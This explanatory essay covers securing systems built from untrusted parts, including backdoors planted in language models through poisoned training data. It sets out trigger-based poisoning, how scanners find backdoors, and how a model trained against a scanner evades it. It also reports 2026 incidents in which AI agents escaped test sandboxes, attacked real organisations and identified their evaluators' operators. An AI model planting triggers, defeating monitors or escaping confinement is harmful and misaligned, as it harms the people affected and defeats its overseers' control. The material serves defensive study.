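Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance after about a month. While testing something else, he noticed that remote logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than they should. The tampered versions had by then reached mainly test releases of Linux, so few working systems were at risk. A more efficient backdoor might have spread much further. Repeated login attempts would not have revealed it, because it ran only commands signed with the attacker's key.

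| Where the tampering happens | Example | Checks that miss it | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | A malicious change by a contributor | Rebuilding and comparing | Reading the source |
| Release package | XZ Utils | Reading the public repository, rebuilding from the package | Building from the repository too and comparing |
| Build machine | SolarWinds | Reading the source, checking the signature | Rebuilding on a separate machine |
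| Compiler | Thompson's login backdoor | Reading the source, rebuilding with the same compiler | Diverse double-compiling |

SolarWinds and XZ Utils are poor evidence of how often such attacks succeed, because people can count only the attacks they discover. Both victims were lucky that someone noticed an oddity and investigated it. Inspecting the original product also cannot cover changes the supplier makes later through automatic updates.

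### How poisoned data installs a backdoor

An AI model has no source code that an inspector could compare with its weights. The nearest equivalent is the training data and the training program. Developers of open-weight models rarely publish all their data, and retraining a large model just to check it would cost too much, so an inspector usually has only the weights to work with.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. Each training example adjusts the weights slightly to make the next token in that example more likely. If a few examples always pair a rare phrase with some unusual behaviour, training strengthens the link between them. The other examples never contain the phrase, so they don't correct the link, and the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent. The phrase is now the trigger of a backdoor. Attackers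 can put such examples on public web pages that developers collect, or in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute jointly trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

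Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the models' output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the output had visibly degraded.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250, it worked at every model size, and perplexity had increased by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where success still depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

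The study trained models to produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach, and a more useful backdoor might need more documents. Its largest model was small by current standards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The study did not test whether a backdoor survives post-training, the stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant.

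Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors survive clean post-training. They poisoned only the initial training data of models with up to 4 billion weights. The backdoors survived, and they worked more often in larger models. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so a buyer who checked only performance would not have noticed the backdoors. In the main experiments, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, or about 100 million tokens, which is far more than 250 documents. The attack was much less reliable at lower rates.

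### Weakness and intent in foreign models

The drone's vision model might come from a developer in a rival country, and tests of such models find plenty of problems. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government office that evaluates AI, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported three main security results:

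- **Hijacking:** agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions if they ran on DeepSeek's most secure model than if they ran on the leading American models.
- **Jailbreaking:** when testers used a common trick for getting around safety training, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
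- **Propaganda:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives.

The first two results show weak defences that anyone can exploit, including China's opponents, so they would make a poor covert weapon. A developer that spent less effort on safety training would produce the same results without any hostile plan. The third suggests political influence on training, which is publicly known, since Chinese rules require AI services to respect official values. CAISI also had an institutional interest, as it belongs to the Commerce Department, which presented the findings as a reason to prefer American AI.

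In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported a result closer to a trigger. It had downloaded the weights of the model DeepSeek-R1 and run the model itself. CrowdStrike gave it 50 coding tasks in 121 variations, some of which mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China, and repeated each prompt five times. Without these mentions, 19% of the code had security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. The model also refused to write code for the banned religious movement Falun Gong in about 45% of cases.

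CrowdStrike's results are weak evidence of a planted backdoor. The Tibet figure rests on about 250 answers and is the highest of 121 results, so it is probably partly luck and the real effect may be smaller. A saboteur would probably want a trigger that works nearly every time, but this one changed the outcome in roughly one answer in twelve. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had taught the model to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow political rules had given certain words negative associations, with worse code as a side effect. The refusals look more deliberate, but users can see them.

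Models can also develop exploitable flaws that nobody planted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call these "natural" trojans in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency. For example, a model might learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker could use that shortcut like a planted trigger.

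The drone's builder can design the aircraft without settling the question of intent, because the exact requirement covers every behaviour of an untrusted part, accidental or malicious. Intent matters more in choosing a supplier, because an honest developer may fix a reported weakness, whereas a hostile developer may replace it with one that is harder to find. The DeepSeek results apply only to models from 2025, so anyone considering a newer model would have to repeat the tests.

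### What scanners can find

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that looks for backdoors in a language model without knowing the trigger or what it does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, 510 times with different settings. Poisoned models often reproduce their poisoned training examples this way, including the trigger.
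2. It searches the output for strings that keep recurring.
3. It scores fragments of those strings by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output less varied and change what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

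The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed sentence, and the scanner detected 36 of these. It also detected five of the six models whose trigger made them write insecure code. When it missed a model, it had either failed to extract the trigger or ranked it too low. The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor.

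The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still clear all 13 about one time in 18. The false alarm rate matters when scanning public collections of models. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a scanner that catches 88% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would find 88 backdoored models among 100,000 and raise about 5,000 false alarms.

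Microsoft's scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this premise on a model with a different sort of trigger, an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor. The test did not run the complete scanner, but it suggests that triggers based on a topic or tone are harder to extract than fixed phrases. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as only one of several defences. Microsoft has not tested the scanner on models that process images, such as the drone's.

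*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared detection methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimising the prompt found generic jailbreaks but never a trigger. Testing individual tokens and ranking them by how often they caused the bad behaviour worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates. A defender facing an unknown phrase of several words has no such list. The backdoored models also became easier to jailbreak in general. That could be a useful warning sign, but poor safety training has the same effect, so DeepSeek's results on jailbreaking do not point to poisoning.

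Inspectors can check a suspect model for a backdoor without running it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of its fine-tuned version and looks for tokens on which the difference acts unusually strongly. The method needs a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model to establish what is usual. In its main test, on models with under a billion weights, it named part of the correct trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

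Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who trained the model to keep the telltale score low. The detection rate fell to zero, and the backdoor still worked every time. The test covered only two backdoor designs, but it shows that a high detection rate is little evidence that a scanner will catch an opponent who knows how it works. A supplier can run any published scanner on its own model and keep adjusting the model until it passes. Reese and colleagues report that analysing weights works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, and much less well on large models.

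### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners will not solve the problem completely, at least for some models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. The proof concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Let D be any test that runs in a reasonable time and outputs 1 if it judges a model to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if

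|Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1]| ≤ negl(n),

where n measures the length of the attacker's key and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero faster than 1 divided by any power of n. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing.

One version of the proof covers inspectors who can only feed inputs to the model and look at its answers. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers normally. Finding an input that sets off the backdoor would require forging a signature, which the proof assumes nobody can do efficiently. The XZ Utils backdoor relied on the same protection. An inspector who can read the model's code might notice the signature check.

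In the stronger version, the inspector can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a type of model that first transforms its input using a large set of random numbers and then learns from the result. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers contain a secret pattern, and telling them from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. According to Khilar, other researchers later proved related results for some image-recognition networks. For one class of networks, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector with unlimited computing power.

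These theorems are consistent with the scanners' successes because the proofs cover an attacker who constructs the weights or controls the randomness in training, whereas the backdoors in the scanner studies came from training on poisoned examples. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that training on poisoned examples can install only a trigger that the model can learn, and that an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct such a trigger. On this argument, a signature check would be too hard to learn from examples. If Kaneko is right, a scanner has a fair chance of finding a backdoor planted by an outsider who posts poisoned web pages, but perhaps no chance of finding one that a skilled developer builds directly. The developer of the drone's vision model may be the party that the drone's builder distrusts.

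### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes weaken or remove an undetectable backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. The proof applies when the true answers that the model is supposed to learn, which the attacker cannot choose, have enough mathematical structure that the answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for others.

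Suppose the true answer f(x) is a linear function with no constant term. Instead of asking the model about x, the user picks a large random number r, asks about x + r and about r, and subtracts:

f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

As with the scrambled inputs to an untrusted chip, the model never receives x itself, so a trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each attempt fails at most about 2% of the time, and the user can repeat it with new values of r and take the median.

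No comparable formula is known for recognising a vehicle in a photograph. Adding a random image to the photograph produces noise, and the model's answer to that noise gives no useful information about the original. Less exact methods, such as further training, also leave a lot of doubt. According to Microsoft's summary of earlier work by Anthropic, several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models. When Khilar restored every weight the detection method had examined to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but cannot be certain that a model is completely clean.

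## Isolating an untrusted part

Inspection cannot rule out backdoors in the drone's vision model, and it may not rule them out in the camera's software either. The builder can still use both if they cannot access anything critical. Isolation means confining a part so that it can affect others only through channels the designer chose. The simplest way is to give the part its own hardware. If the camera's software runs on a separate chip with one cable to the rest of the drone, it can affect other parts only through that cable. But each extra computer adds weight and uses power, so designers often run trusted and untrusted software on one processor and must isolate them another way.

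### The reference monitor

The US Air Force met this problem around 1970, as people with different security clearances began to share large computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data and allows or refuses it under set rules. Anderson made three demands of it:

- The system must always invoke it, because a check that a program can go around protects nothing.
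- It must be tamper-proof, because otherwise an attacker would simply change the rules.
- It must be small enough for people to verify, because an error in the monitor can undermine every decision it makes.

Ordinary operating systems don't meet the last requirement. Linux has tens of millions of lines of source code. A given machine loads only some of them, but a flaw in any loaded device driver can give an attacker control over all the checks.

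### Dividing one processor

The kernel is the core of an operating system and has full control of the hardware. Designers who tried to build a reference monitor into a small kernel found that the kernel grew because they kept adding trusted functions to it. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, suggested giving the kernel much less to do. The designer first imagines that every part of the system has its own computer, with cables only between parts that need to talk. A separation kernel then runs this imaginary network on one processor. It keeps the parts separate and carries messages only between those that are connected, while trusted parts outside the kernel decide which messages are acceptable.

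A companion report, Rushby's *Verification of Secure Systems* (1981), describes how to verify such a kernel. The idea is to prove that no compartment can tell the shared machine from a private one. Let view_c(s) be everything that compartment c can observe when the machine is in state s. If a different compartment acts and takes the machine from s to s′, then

view_c(s′) = view_c(s).

Another condition is that how c's actions change its view must depend only on that view, so c cannot read other compartments' data. Together these conditions rule out any influence between compartments except through the channels the designer allows.

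Suppose the drone's camera software contains malicious code that tries to read the key for the encrypted radio link, which belongs to another compartment. The request fails as follows:

1. The camera software executes an ordinary instruction to load data from some address. The address is virtual, which means that it refers to a place in memory only by way of a lookup table.
2. The processor's memory management unit, a circuit that handles every such access, looks up the address in the camera compartment's page tables. These list the blocks of physical memory that the compartment may use and whether it may write to them.
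3. The tables have no entry that leads to the key, so the circuit refuses the load.
4. The processor suspends the camera software and hands control to the kernel.
5. The kernel reports the fault to a component that the designer has appointed, or leaves the camera software suspended, and lets the next compartment run.

The camera software cannot add the missing entry, because the page tables are in memory that only the kernel can write to. The kernel would reject a request to add it unless the designer had given the compartment that right. The hardware checks every access, so the kernel can stay small because it has to act only when something changes or goes wrong.

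### What the seL4 proof establishes

seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel with only the minimum of functions, and designers can use it as a separation kernel. Its developers wrote a mathematical proof about its code and had a computer program check every step. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they describe four main results:

- Every behaviour of the kernel's C code is one that its formal specification predicts. This excludes whole classes of error, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
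- No compartment can ever gain more access than the system's access policy gives it.
- No compartment can change data that the policy does not allow it to change.
- No compartment can learn about another without permission, except through timing.

The proof took far more work than the code. According to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the developers finished the first proof in 2009. That proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. By 2015, additional proofs had brought the total to about 500,000 lines. The ratio in the first proof is a strong reason to isolate most software instead of verifying it. At the same rate, an aircraft program of 87,000 lines would need more than two million lines of proof.

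A proof about C code alone leaves the compiler as a trusted part, and Thompson's attack showed what a corrupted compiler can do. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proofs for some types of processor extend to the binary code that the machine runs, which removes the compiler from the trusted computing base. When the developers wrote their overview, the full chain of proofs covered only one processor architecture, ARMv7, so a builder has to check which proofs apply to a chosen chip.

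The seL4 developers list five things that the proof takes for granted:

| Assumption | What an error there could do |
|---|---|
| Assembly code, which among other things switches between compartments | Leave one compartment's data where the next can read it |
| Boot code, which sets up the kernel | Start the kernel in a state that the proof does not cover |
| Machine interface, the short functions that control the hardware | Fail to apply a change to the page tables |
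| Hardware | Break any guarantee, through a design flaw or a trojan |
| Direct memory access, by which devices read and write memory themselves | Let a device go around the page tables |

The list shows reviewers where to look. As a developer explains in *Which code is verified?*, the proof fails if the kernel calls any function that has neither a proof nor a stated assumption. A builder also has to trust the proof-checking program and judge whether the specification describes what the system needs.

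Even a correct kernel will enforce a wrong configuration. A system as large as a drone's can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and access rights, and one mistake could open a path between compartments. The seL4 team therefore built a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the two match. They also proved the correctness of a precise model of the program that sets up this configuration at start-up, but not yet of the program's code.

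### DARPA's two aircraft

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested these methods on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. It hired a "Red Team" of professional attackers from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS (Aviation Today, *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research*, 2016). They began with the original software of two aircraft, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter of about two tonnes that can fly itself.

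Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the Red Team easily broke into both aircraft. It compromised the quadcopter in several ways, including by hijacking its unencrypted radio link and flooding it with messages. It broke into the helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving other companies' components, and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

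Each aircraft has a flight computer, which controls the motors or rotors, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground and runs the camera. On the quadcopter, engineers rewrote the flight software in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common memory errors. They put seL4 on the mission computer and another verified operating system on the flight computer. The camera software remained untrusted and ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own copy of Linux. It could reach the rest of the aircraft only through a trusted component, which passed only authenticated commands to the flight computer.

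Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. They first moved its entire mission software, 87,000 lines of C++, into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security by itself, since a flaw anywhere in the program still exposed the rest. They then split the program into compartments and rewrote its critical parts in Ivory. Finally, they rewrote part of the flight computer's software but kept its commercial operating system, VxWorks, because the hardware required it. The team accepted an unverified system there because only the mission computer had contact with the outside world.

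The Red Team assessed the new software after every stage, with access to all the design documents, models, analysis results, source code and executables. An account that the Lifeboat Foundation republished says the team had six weeks with the drone at one point. At first the team attacked only by radio, and later also from inside the aircraft. On the helicopter, the engineers gave it full administrator control of the camera's virtual machine, as though an earlier attack had already succeeded.

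The Red Team found no exploitable flaw in the rebuilt software of either aircraft. In a demonstration flight, attackers who had taken complete control of the original quadcopter tried the same methods on the rebuilt one, but it finished its mission. In February 2017 the engineers attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, according to DARPA (2025). They used a compromised device in a maintenance USB socket to inject a virus, which was meant to spread from the data-logging software and disable the camera. They also used malicious camera software, simulating sabotage by a supplier, to try to divert the helicopter into forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the virus did not disable the camera, the route did not change and the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

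### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one shows only that these attackers found no way in with the time they had. Repeated failures do not give a reliable probability that the next attack will fail, because the next attacker may know a technique that the earlier ones lacked.

The HACMS result is stronger evidence of security than most failed attacks. Attackers in the same programme had broken into the original helicopter within an hour, so they were competent and the rebuilding made their job much harder. They also had more information and access than a real enemy would usually get. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* describes a later public trial at DEF CON, a hacker conference, and calls the rebuilt quadcopter unhackable, though a few days at a conference cannot show that.

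The attacks complement the proof, which covers every possible input, including those the Red Team never thought of, but only if its assumptions hold. The attacks test few inputs, but they run on the real machine, where a false assumption would show. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) quotes Darren Cofer, who led the work, as saying that the team had proofs that its systems contained no exploitable vulnerabilities. That goes beyond what the team proved. The seL4 developers wrote that the tools did not yet provide an overall proof of a system's security. The helicopter's networking code was ordinary C, and neither VxWorks nor most of the tool that assembled the final software had a proof.

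The requirements also left out some attacks. The team assumed that an enemy can always jam the radio and that any command from an authorised user is legitimate, so someone who stole an operator's identity could crash the aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who threatens the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring when either is used alone, and argues for combining them.

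### Compartments inside a program

A separation kernel does not protect pieces of software in the same compartment from each other. If the drone's camera program includes a library that decodes pictures, an attacker who uses a malicious picture to take over the library can also take over the rest of the program. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, is meant to enforce boundaries within a program.

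Programs find their data through pointers, which on an ordinary processor are plain numbers. A program that miscalculates a pointer, or an attacker who alters one, can reach any memory in the same compartment. CHERI replaces pointers with capabilities, which contain the address, the limits of the memory area they cover and the permitted uses, such as reading or writing. The processor checks the limits and permissions each time a program uses a capability. It also keeps a hidden tag on every valid capability and clears the tag if a program tampers with the capability. Code can narrow a capability before passing it on, but cannot widen it.

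The camera program could therefore give the picture decoder only two capabilities, one to read the incoming picture and one to write the decoded result. Malicious code that took over the decoder could corrupt that result but would have no valid pointer to anything else.

Capabilities take up twice as much space as ordinary 64-bit pointers, which slows programs that use many pointers. Arm, the British chip designer, built a prototype CHERI processor called Morello. Cambridge researchers ran standard benchmark programs on it and estimated that a mature design would lose about 2% to 3% of its speed, though the prototype lost more. Existing code can need few changes to work with the pointer checks. Researchers who converted about six million lines of desktop software had to change roughly 0.026% of them. Dividing a program into compartments adds further overhead, which depends on how often the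 compartments call each other.

In the largest attack trial on such hardware, a 2020 DARPA contest, more than 580 security researchers spent about 13,000 hours attacking several experimental secure processors, including CHERI. They found ten vulnerabilities, and most of the critical ones arose where the hardware, its firmware and the operating system interacted. The total covers all the designs, so it is weak evidence about CHERI alone. Microsoft's security team examined the memory errors reported to it in 2019 and judged that CHERI, with some additional protections, would have blocked at least two thirds of them. That judgement covers only known flaws, and attackers who faced CHERI would look for others.

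### Ways around the walls

Some devices bypass the page tables. A camera interface often writes each picture straight into memory, because having the processor copy it would be slow. The memory management unit checks only the processor's memory accesses, so a malicious device could overwrite the kernel. Many larger chips have a second unit, called an IOMMU, which applies page tables to devices, and the kernel has to set it up correctly. If a small chip has no IOMMU, the builder must either trust the device or connect it by a cable that carries data without giving access to memory.

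Compartments can also communicate through a covert channel, which passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as timing. Suppose the camera software shares a processor with a malicious logging program that is allowed to use the radio. Both use the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. To send a 1, the camera software fills the cache during its turn, and to send a 0 it leaves the cache alone. The logging program times its own reads, which are slower after a 1. At 500 turns a second, the camera software could pass on a 64-bit position in about an eighth of a second. A kernel can clear the cache between turns and give every compartment a fixed time slot, but this slows the system and works only if the hardware allows the kernel to clear everything the compartments share.

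The processor may have a flaw. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, which let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel processors. These processors sometimes ran instructions before finishing the permission check. They discarded the results when the check failed, but left traces in the cache that a program could measure. In the drone example, access would still have been refused, but the key could have leaked anyway. A flaw like this leaves a kernel's proof valid but makes its assumption about the hardware false. A trojan in the processor could have the same effect.

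Large commercial programs are hard to divide because their parts often share data freely, and a buyer without the source code cannot separate them. A system builder can put the whole program in one compartment, as Boeing did at first, but a compartment protects only what is outside it. A spreadsheet program that handles secret and public files together therefore gains little from a compartment. The seL4 developers say their method suits systems whose security depends on the connections between parts and perhaps a few small trusted components. It is less suited to systems whose connections change while they run, or whose security depends on many large components behaving correctly.

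### Ordinary confinement in 2026

Most organisations confine untrusted software with firewalls, passwords and ordinary operating systems, without proof that these will contain it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence that AI can get through such barriers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* describes a test in which models had to gain administrator control of the research department's systems on a simulated company network, without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

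Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 74% under the same conditions. Those conditions helped the attacker in several ways, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest list:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection software on its computers, but no person or AI responded to the attack.
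- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials.
- A Windows feature that isolates sensitive data by means of virtual machines was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

The missing Windows feature matters most here because it is the protection most similar to a separation kernel. The test therefore shows that AI can defeat good conventional security, but not how it would perform against stronger isolation. Runs of the newer model were cheap, at a median of $168 and about 15 hours each. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely",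 that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

Models have also left real test environments. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* recounts two disclosures from the summer of 2026. OpenAI said its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said its Claude models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's models got past the protections of an isolated environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. In Anthropic's case, a testing partner had mistakenly left the environment connected to the internet.

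AISI disclosed a similar problem in one of its own cyber tests, where agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In an earlier trial, an agent stayed inside its sandbox (a confined environment for running software) but still worked out AISI's name, a human operator's identity and a timeline of some of the institute's research. Designers may overlook what an untrusted part can learn if they consider only the damage it can do.

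Configuration errors contributed to both AISI's network result and Anthropic's incident. A better kernel would not have prevented them, but a tool that proves a configuration matches its design might have, on a system small enough for such a proof. Everyone else has little time, because Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. The drone's small vision model does not pose this threat, but a capable agent on the drone's ground station could search for a way out of its compartment even if nobody had planted one.

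## Controlling what crosses between trusted and untrusted parts

A compartment is useful only if something can pass in or out of it. The drone's camera must deliver pictures, its operators must send commands by radio, and an AI agent on the ground station must read reports and pass on results. Each opening could also let in an attack or leak a secret. Designers control these openings with encryption, one-way links, filters that rebuild files and, for AI agents, software that tracks where each piece of data came from.

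### Two layers of encryption

Encryption lets a message cross an untrusted network. The sender's device turns the message into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key, and adds a code that lets the receiver detect any alteration. The sender and receiver then don't have to trust the network to keep the message secret or unaltered. The network's operators can still block the traffic and see how much of it passes and when.

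The device that does the encrypting is a trusted part, because it handles the message in readable form. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's own secrets, lets agencies use ordinary commercial products for this job under a programme called Commercial Solutions for Classified. According to NSA's *CSfC Customer Handbook*, agencies can set up such a system in months, not years. NSA does not rely on any single product. Its designs for linking sites and mobile devices call for "two nested, independent" tunnels, which work as follows:

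1. An inner device encrypts the message.
2. An outer device encrypts the result again with a different key.
3. The untrusted network carries the doubly encrypted data.
4. At the far end, another outer device removes the outer layer, and another inner device recovers the message.

The inner and outer encryption devices must come from different manufacturers, or from one manufacturer whose products NSA considers independent enough. If the outer device has a backdoor that switches off its encryption, the network still carries only the inner ciphertext. If the inner device hides a copy of the message in its output, the outer device encrypts the copy along with everything else. A malicious inner device could still signal through the timing or size of the packets it sends, because the outer layer does not fully hide either.

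The benefit of the second layer depends on how the failures are related:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of defeating each of two layers, A and B. If the failures are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1 in 10,000. If one in ten failures of A has a cause that also defeats B, such as a software library that both makers use, the chance rises to about 1 in 900. If every failure has a shared cause, the chance is 1 in 100, and the second layer adds no protection.

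Buying from two makers removes some shared causes of failure, such as a bug in one company's code or a saboteur on its staff, but not others, such as an administrator who configures both devices badly. NSA requires laboratory tests of each product and a promise from its maker to fix vulnerabilities promptly, and agencies usually have to renew their registration each year. These measures would not help if the mathematics behind both layers were weak.

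### A weakness in the mathematics

Encrypted connections normally use two kinds of cryptography. Two devices first agree on a key over the open network, which is safe only as long as nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. They then use that key to encrypt the data, usually with a cipher called AES. Makers of commercial products write their own code but take the algorithms from public standards, and NSA narrows the choice further with its own approved list.

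On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found flaws in some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased AI models. The flaws are in the mathematics, not in anyone's code. They do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

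The statement does not give the algorithms, the methods or the cost of an attack, and it leaves open whether the two companies found the same weakness. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms in use.

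Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are weak. In a warning issued on 2 December, NSA told operators to look for several kinds of algorithm, including elliptic curves other than two large ones, P-384 and P-521. Elliptic curves are mathematical structures that devices use to agree on keys and sign messages. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) inferred from the warning that the common 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than people thought, while P-384 and RSA, an older method, might serve as a stopgap.

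*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects two other reactions. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve, was broken, though cryptographers may call a curve broken even when the attack is impractical. Matthew Prince, whose company Cloudflare had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Valsorda's reading fits the wording of the warning best, but it is still an inference.

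A mathematical weakness is present in every correct implementation, so two suppliers give no protection if both layers use the weak algorithm. Suppose breaking one key agreement takes 2ᵏ steps. An attacker who has recorded the traffic breaks the outer layer, finds the inner key agreement inside and breaks that in the same way. The total is

2ᵏ + 2ᵏ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps.

The second layer therefore only doubles the work, so if k is low enough to make the first attack practical, the second is practical too.

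If Valsorda is right, installations that followed NSA's rules for classified data avoided the worst of this because the approved list already excluded 256-bit curves, not because they used two suppliers. Any future improvement in attacks on elliptic curves would also affect both layers if both use P-384.

Switching both layers to the post-quantum standards would replace one shared dependence with another. Two of the main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on them, but it is far from practical. In ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall well short of what the attack needs. He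 still advises organisations to consider hybrids, which combine different kinds of mathematics so that an attacker has to defeat each one.

The most widely available hybrid combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve. NSA now accepts it, but on Valsorda's reading the curve is the weak half, so the combination is little stronger than ML-KEM alone. Operators can get more independence by mixing in a secret key they deliver by hand.

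Both layers also normally depend on AES to encrypt the data. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one. The attack affects no system in use, so sharing AES is still reasonable, but it is a single point of failure.

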